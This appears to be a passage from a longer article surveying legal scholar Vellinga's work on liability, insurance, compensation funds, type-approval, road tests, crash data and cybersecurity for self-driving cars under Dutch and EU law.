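In *Autonoom en toch gecrasht* (2022), Hopman argued that existing law would protect victims of self-driving cars poorly. He worked for a personal injury law firm, and his main concern was proof. A self-driving car learns from data instead of following programmed rules, so its producer cannot predict how it will react in every case, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards why it reacted as it did. He wanted strict liability for AI and compulsory insurance under which the owner's insurer pays.

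Hopman listed Vellinga among the scholars who considered the current system inadequate for victims. That fits her criticism of the defences available to producers, but in 2014 she found that the cyclist's position did not get worse. Hopman's argument is strongest for people in cars, who often have to prove a defect.

The new directive eases that problem. Courts can order producers to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. This presumption would probably apply to a car that drives through a red light because it fails to recognise the light. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect was likely. De Bruin's case would still be difficult, because the cyclists' own mistake may have caused the swerve.

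The owner's conduct also matters more to victims in other cars. Vellinga expects owners to install updates and check sensors, and she considers an owner who neglects this to be at fault, so a motorist could claim damages for negligence. This duty is reasonable if the car clearly warns its owner and refuses to drive when a sensor is covered in mud. But it adds little when updates install automatically, and few owners could detect a badly calibrated sensor.

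In 2014 Vellinga also considered a car with no controls except an emergency brake. She compared the user to a train passenger, who may read or sleep but must pull the brake if he sees someone's coat caught in the door. The user would have to act if he noticed something going wrong, but would have no duty to watch the road. She recognised that he might mistake a safe manoeuvre for a dangerous one and cause a pile-up by stopping.

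### First-party insurance

Under ordinary liability insurance, a victim claims from the insurer of the person who is liable. Under first-party insurance, people in a car claim from that car's insurer, whoever caused the accident. In the Dutch summary, Vellinga asked whether it was time for such a system but did not answer. In an article on producer liability for the Dutch law journal *Ars Aequi*, Vellinga (2021) returned to traffic insurance and also explored a compensation fund.

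Van Wees, her co-author on road tests, has favoured first-party insurance since 2004. He set out the case in *Zelfrijdende auto's, aansprakelijkheid en verzekering* (van Wees, 2016). Victims would avoid long disputes about fault, which can harm their recovery, and drivers would be covered even in accidents involving no other vehicle. Insurers would save on handling costs and could reward people for buying safer cars. In the version he discussed, the car's insurance would still cover cyclists and pedestrians.

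The main objection is the price, since the Dutch government calculated in the 1990s that compensating nearly all traffic victims would raise premiums by 44 to 52%. Van Wees thought that safer cars might offset this increase. He also left room for insurers to recover money from one another afterwards, so that the party who caused the damage could still pay. Such recovery matters for Vellinga's concern about influence, because a producer has less reason to improve its software if an insurer cannot recover money from it.

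Van Wees and Akkermans (2020), in *Naar een toekomstbestendig compensatiesysteem voor verkeersongevallen*, described growing support for the idea. A study for the European Parliament had recommended no-fault insurance for self-driving cars, and a 2018 British law had in effect introduced first-party insurance for them. Dutch insurers were planning a much smaller step for 2021. Motorists could then claim for damage to their cars from their own insurer, but only if the other party was liable, and not for injuries.

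The British system covers only self-driving cars, and Hopman proposed the same limit. Van Wees rejected it in 2016 because he doubted that the law could draw a workable line between self-driving cars and others, and saw no good reason to protect some victims better than others. Britain addresses the first objection by having the government designate which vehicles are covered. The unequal treatment remains, and it is hard to justify to someone who suffers the same injury in an ordinary crash. It may be acceptable as a first step, since people in ordinary cars would lose nothing.

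Vellinga's view of the owner's duties raises the question of who pays when an owner neglects them. The British law also addresses this for software updates. If an owner knowingly fails to install a safety-critical update, the insurer may refuse to cover the owner's own injuries. It must still pay other victims, though it can recover money from the owner in some cases. The same rule in the Netherlands would give owners a reason to install updates without making an injured cyclist or motorist wait for a dispute about who neglected their duties to be resolved.

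### A compensation fund

Vellinga later designed a compensation fund for injuries caused by high-risk AI systems in general. It would cover death, physical injury and recognised psychological harm, while liability law would still cover property damage. Victims would not have to prove a defect, because that requirement could delay payment. The companies that develop the systems and put them on the market would finance the fund. For companies outside the EU, the distributor would pay.

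Vellinga took ideas for her proposed fund from existing ones. Oil companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea pay into an international fund for pollution from tankers, so those who profit from a risky activity share its cost. New Zealand compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return largely bars them from suing for damages. Vellinga wanted to keep a larger role for liability law, which would still apply to losses her fund did not cover. She also suggested letting the fund recover its payments from whoever was liable.

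In the Netherlands, such a fund would help the woman in De Bruin's example far more than the two cyclists, who already have a claim against the owner. It would overlap with compulsory motor insurance, which collects premiums and handles claims for almost every car. First-party insurance could protect the same people without a new institution, so the case for a fund is stronger for AI systems that have no compulsory insurance.

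Vellinga acknowledged that further research was needed to show whether a fund weakens the incentive to prevent harm. If every producer paid the same contribution per car, a careless producer would pay no more than a careful one. Basing contributions on each producer's accident record would reduce that problem, as would letting the fund recover its money from the producer of a defective car.

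## Public authorities, cybersecurity and wider work on AI law

Vellinga's thesis deals not only with owners, producers and insurers, the obvious parties to pay for an accident, but also with public authorities, which decide whether a vehicle may use the road and what condition the road is in. In the Dutch summary, she observed that lawyers had given little attention to the liability of the authority that approves vehicles, and expected automated driving to change that.

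### Approving the way a car drives

A new type of car needs type-approval before it can use public roads in the European Union. The manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state, such as the RDW in the Netherlands, and the approval then covers every vehicle of that type throughout the Union. For an ordinary car, the authority examines technical characteristics such as road-holding, braking and lighting, and the driver decides how to use them. In an automated vehicle, the hardware and software largely determine the driving as well. Vellinga argued that such a vehicle's technical characteristics and its behaviour in traffic are inseparable, so the authority will have to assess both. The UN's June 2026 safety regulations for automated driving systems support her argument.

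Her argument matters for liability because Dutch law applies an open standard to roads, as it does to products. A road is defective if it does not meet the requirements people may set for it in the circumstances. Approval helps determine what people may expect of roads and products.

Suppose an approval authority approves a car for a certain road, knowing that the car needs good lane markings to find its position. People may then expect that road to suit the car. If the markings are missing and the car crashes, the road may be defective and the road authority liable. Vellinga therefore advised approval authorities and road authorities to consult each other closely, so that an approval does not require too much of the roads.

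This reasoning works well for a car approved for specific roads, as in her example. It is harder to accept for a general European approval, because an authority in one country could then raise the standard for a town abroad that had no say in the decision and no money for repainting. A court might instead find the car defective, since worn markings are common and a car sold for public roads should cope with them.

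The report that Vellinga edited for the ITU mentions two lawsuits from 2019 against road authorities in the United States. Relatives of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway median while on Autopilot, sued the State of California over the condition of the highway. The estate of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, sued the city of Tempe and the State of Arizona over their supervision of road tests, and the city also over the design of a median. Both cars had a person behind the wheel, so neither case settles what happens when there is no driver.

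In Vellinga's example of a defective product, the authority has approved a car for use in the rain. Its user may then expect to drive on safely through a shower, and a car that cannot do so may be defective. ITU's report goes further, in that the user may expect this even if the approval merely fails to limit the car to sunny weather. The producer can avoid the problem by making the car stop safely when its sensors detect rain, and the UN's vehicle standards forum could make this compulsory. The report cites Vellinga's thesis for this idea of "liability by design", in which technical rules help settle in advance who will be liable. Another example is a Level 4 car without a steering wheel or pedals, because nobody can say afterwards that its user should have intervened.

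Approval can raise the standard for producers without protecting those who comply with the rules. According to ITU's report, compliance with mandatory requirements is a defence under the 1985 Product Liability Directive only if compliance itself caused the defect. In 2015 Vellinga and her co-author argued that approval limits what can be expected of a manufacturer in criminal law. The two positions are compatible because criminal punishment, unlike product liability, normally requires blame.

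The authority itself can also be liable. Vellinga imagined an authority that approves a car for all weather, although its own tests and the producer's information clearly show that the car is unsuited to darkness or rain. That is an easy case because the authority knew of the danger. A victim would find it much harder to win if the authority had tested the car properly but missed a rare fault, which is the more likely situation with complex software.

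She also mentioned criticism of the RDW for approving the Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which takes over some of the driver's tasks but does not make the car self-driving. The RDW's approval also applied in Germany. The German vehicle authority warned owners in 2016 that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and the country's federal highway research institute concluded after extensive tests that the car was a considerable danger to traffic. More recently, the University of Groningen has listed among Vellinga's press items two articles about Tesla's pressure on European regulators to approve its "Full Self-Driving" system.

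### Road tests

Manufacturers need to test on public roads long before they have a vehicle ready for approval. In January 2016 the WEpod, a small shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals, drove 200 metres across the Wageningen university campus. Later that year it was due to start on a six-kilometre route to and from the railway station at up to 25 km/h, at first with a steward who could intervene with a joystick. The 2015 ministry report and the article based on it dealt with the legal basis for such tests.

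Vellinga and colleagues found that countries generally allowed tests of self-driving cars as long as someone in the vehicle could intervene as a driver would. Nevada required two people in the car and a recorder that saved sensor data from the 30 seconds before an accident. Florida required only one person. California also required the car to be able to stop completely if the person inside did not take over. Sweden had the most ambitious plan, in which Volvo would put 100 self-driving cars on selected roads around Gothenburg in 2017 with ordinary consumers in them.

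The Dutch government could exempt a test car from technical requirements and from the detailed traffic rules, but many duties of drivers are in the Road Traffic Act itself. The supervisor of a test car is not its driver in the ordinary sense, because he does not determine its speed and direction and only steps in when something goes wrong. The three authors found a way around this in the rules on driving lessons. The Act also treats anyone who has a vehicle driven under his "immediate supervision" as a driver, a provision meant for instructors and examiners. The requirement of a lesson or driving test is in a lower regulation, from which the government can grant an exemption. With that exemption, the supervisor of a test car becomes its legal driver.

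Vellinga and her co-authors responded to the objection that the legislator was thinking of supervision over a human learner. They argued that the wording does not exclude supervision of a car, and that interpretation can keep a statute up to date. Their solution also fits Vellinga's later view that responsibility should lie with someone who can influence the driving, as a supervisor with brakes and a steering wheel can.

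The government cannot waive the requirement that supervision be immediate, but the authors thought a supervisor in a control room could meet it if he could see the traffic and intervene as well as someone in the car. They did not rule out one person supervising several cars, though this would depend on how well the systems warn him. That is a very loose reading of "immediate", because two cars may need him at the same moment.

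They also considered what should happen after a crash. The offence of leaving the scene of an accident presupposes a human who can stay there. The government could make it a condition of the exemption that a remote supervisor stops the car at once and calls the emergency services, but the only sanction for a breach would be to withdraw the exemption. A car without a legal driver would need software that makes it stop and call for help after a collision. They left open whether a car could also be made to stop when it causes an accident without being hit, for instance because another driver swerves to avoid it.

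They concluded that tests without a supervisor who counts as the driver would require far-reaching changes to the law. They wanted statutory requirements for testers and test cars once the field became easier to survey, and suggested drawing ideas from the American rules. The Netherlands has since made some of those changes. According to *Criminal liability for self-driving cars*, a page by the Dutch law firm Law & More, Article 149aa of the Road Traffic Act now allows experiments without a driver in the vehicle under certain conditions.

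In her 2017 comparison, Vellinga asked whether the legal instruments used by California (binding rules), the United Kingdom (non-binding rules) and the Netherlands (exemptions) suited what each wanted to achieve. An exemption lets the authority adapt the conditions to each test, for example by setting a maximum speed or allowing only roads without cyclists, but a company cannot tell in advance exactly what it will have to do. Binding rules solve that problem but are slower to change. The British code of practice is non-binding, but Vellinga and colleagues noted its warning that failure to follow it may count against a tester in court, while compliance gives no immunity.

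Vellinga's two later studies for the ministry concern systems closer to ordinary use. According to the University of Groningen, one covers the legal aspects of automated lane keeping systems and automated driving systems, and the other is a comparative study of the legal framework for automated driving systems.

### The Molly problem

ITU's report of December 2021 again dealt with what a car should do after a crash. In its hypothetical case, a young girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits her, and nobody sees it happen. The report's question is what data the public would expect the vehicle to have recorded. The Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised the case as a much more likely counterpart to the "trolley problem", in which a vehicle must choose whom to hit.

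Sebastian Krügel, Matthias Uhl and Bryn Balcombe, three other contributors to the report, had surveyed people about whether automated vehicles should stop, call the police and record the scene after an accident. Most respondents thought that the vehicles should do all three and believed that they would, although no rule guaranteed it. Respondents were willing to pay for the necessary technology, but clearly less willing to pay for it than to use vehicles that had it. The three researchers saw this gap as a sign that the market alone might not provide the technology and that regulation might be needed. That reading is cautious, since respondents only stated what they would pay and did not have to pay it.

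The group wanted vehicles to detect and record every accident if possible. According to the report, a vehicle that respects people's preferences would otherwise have to avoid manoeuvres in which it might hit someone without noticing. This is a better argument for good sensors than for changing how a car steers, because a car should choose the manoeuvre that is least likely to hurt anyone.

Another part of the report applies twenty recommendations by a European Commission expert group to Molly's case. The developer should be able to show whether and when the vehicle detected Molly, whether it classified her as a pedestrian, what it predicted she would do and which other hazards it was tracking. Records of near misses would also be useful, though companies may be reluctant to share them. Continual monitoring also collects data about people who never agreed to it, and a child like Molly could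 consent only through a parent or guardian. According to the report, investigating a crash is probably a lawful basis for using such data, but the rules on combining and analysing it are immature.

Vellinga was the main editor, so these conclusions are the group's and not necessarily hers. The part on European liability law is probably closest to her own views, since it repeatedly relies on her thesis. It explains that a victim may need the recorded data to prove a defect. Under the 1985 directive, access to that data depended on national procedural law. The new directive's rules on disclosing evidence should make the data easier to obtain.

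This part of the report also rejects treating the vehicle and its software "driver" as two separate products. If they were separate products and a car ran a red light, the victim would have to find out whether the brakes had failed or the software had misread the signal. Treating them as one product means the victim only has to show that the car should have stopped and did not.

Article 34 bis, the treaty amendment, leaves the rules for automated driving to each state. The report also warns that, as a result, people may come to expect different behaviour from the same vehicle in different countries, and manufacturers may press states with little bargaining power to adopt favourable laws.

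### Cybersecurity

Recorded data and remote updates require a connection to the outside world, which a hacker can exploit. In 2015 two hackers reached the controls of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and slowed it down on a highway. In 2022 Vellinga proposed six principles for vehicle cybersecurity law. The law should prevent unauthorised access, limit the damage if someone gets in, and ensure that the vehicle is made secure again. It should also provide compensation for victims, hold hackers responsible, and keep vehicles secure throughout their lives.

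She concluded that legislators had focused on the first principle. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a system for identifying and managing cyber threats, and Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. Both have applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022. Neither requires a manufacturer to isolate the steering and brakes from the entertainment system, so a hacker who gets past the first barrier may be able to do what the Jeep hackers did.

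Vellinga wrote *Under Attack* (2025) with Trix Mulder, also her co-author on automated decision-making, who now works at the Hanze University of Applied Sciences in Groningen. They compared the vehicle rules with the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The Act does not cover cars, on the assumption that the vehicle rules offer the same protection. They tested that assumption by asking whether a smartphone would be more secure than a car.

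Under the Act, a smartphone must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. The manufacturer may assess compliance itself. It also decides how long it will deal with vulnerabilities, though this must normally be at least five years. The UN rules for cars mainly cover the manufacturer's internal processes. An approval authority checks these and can withdraw its approval, and the manufacturer's duties last until no vehicle of that type is in operation.

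Vellinga and Mulder concluded that they could not fully answer their question, because much depends on how the parties interpret the rules. Their comparison does suggest that cars have stricter checks and longer protection, while phones have more concrete requirements. The longer protection is valuable for a fifteen-year-old car, but less so if no rule specifies when the manufacturer must supply an update.

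Their most convincing point is that a weak security check on a phone can undermine a stricter one on a car. A driver may connect a phone, which its manufacturer has assessed itself, to the entertainment system of a car that an independent authority has approved. The danger arises if nothing separates that system from the steering. They wanted EU member states to prevent the UN rules from falling behind, and the EU to add its own requirements for vehicles if necessary. A requirement to isolate safety-critical controls would be the obvious first addition, since it would help however a hacker got in.

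### The AI Act and other subjects

In *Trustworthy AI on the Road*, Vellinga (2026) pointed out that automated vehicles count as high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but that the Act's requirements for such systems do not apply to them directly. She finished the chapter in April 2024 and based it on the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act kept the exclusion. Vellinga and Mulder explained that the high-risk requirements affect vehicles only because new EU measures under the vehicle regulations must take them into account.

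Vellinga compared the proposal with the work of two expert groups on ethics and identified four shared concerns: technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, and human oversight. She found that existing law dealt reasonably well with the first two. Vehicle regulations cover safety and cybersecurity, and the General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data in any sector. She found that existing law did not sufficiently cover transparency or human oversight.

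The largest gap in transparency concerned what users are told. Product liability gives manufacturers some reason to explain what a car can and cannot do, since a car may count as defective if the information about it is poor. That explanation helps someone who buys a car, but a passenger in a driverless taxi can make few decisions with it. After an accident like Molly's, it matters more that investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

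Human oversight is a more awkward requirement, because automated vehicles are meant to drive without a human taking part in their decisions. Vellinga suggested that oversight during development, combined with more extensive testing, might be enough. She also cited German law, which requires "technical supervision" of automated vehicles in operation. The German solution resembles the remote supervisor she and her co-authors had described in 2016. She preferred common European rules on both subjects, with national legislation as the alternative.

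Her other recent publications listed by the University of Groningen apply similar questions to neighbouring fields. Two are about data law, including one on sharing mobility data in a planned European "data space". Another is about the legal challenges of autonomous shipping, the field from which she had borrowed a model for traffic rules. A study of medical AI uses prostate cancer radiology to examine what the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules require once a product is on the market.

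She has also written about three articles of the AI Act on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 sets out providers' obligations, Article 54 covers their authorised representatives, and Article 55 adds obligations for providers whose models pose systemic risk.
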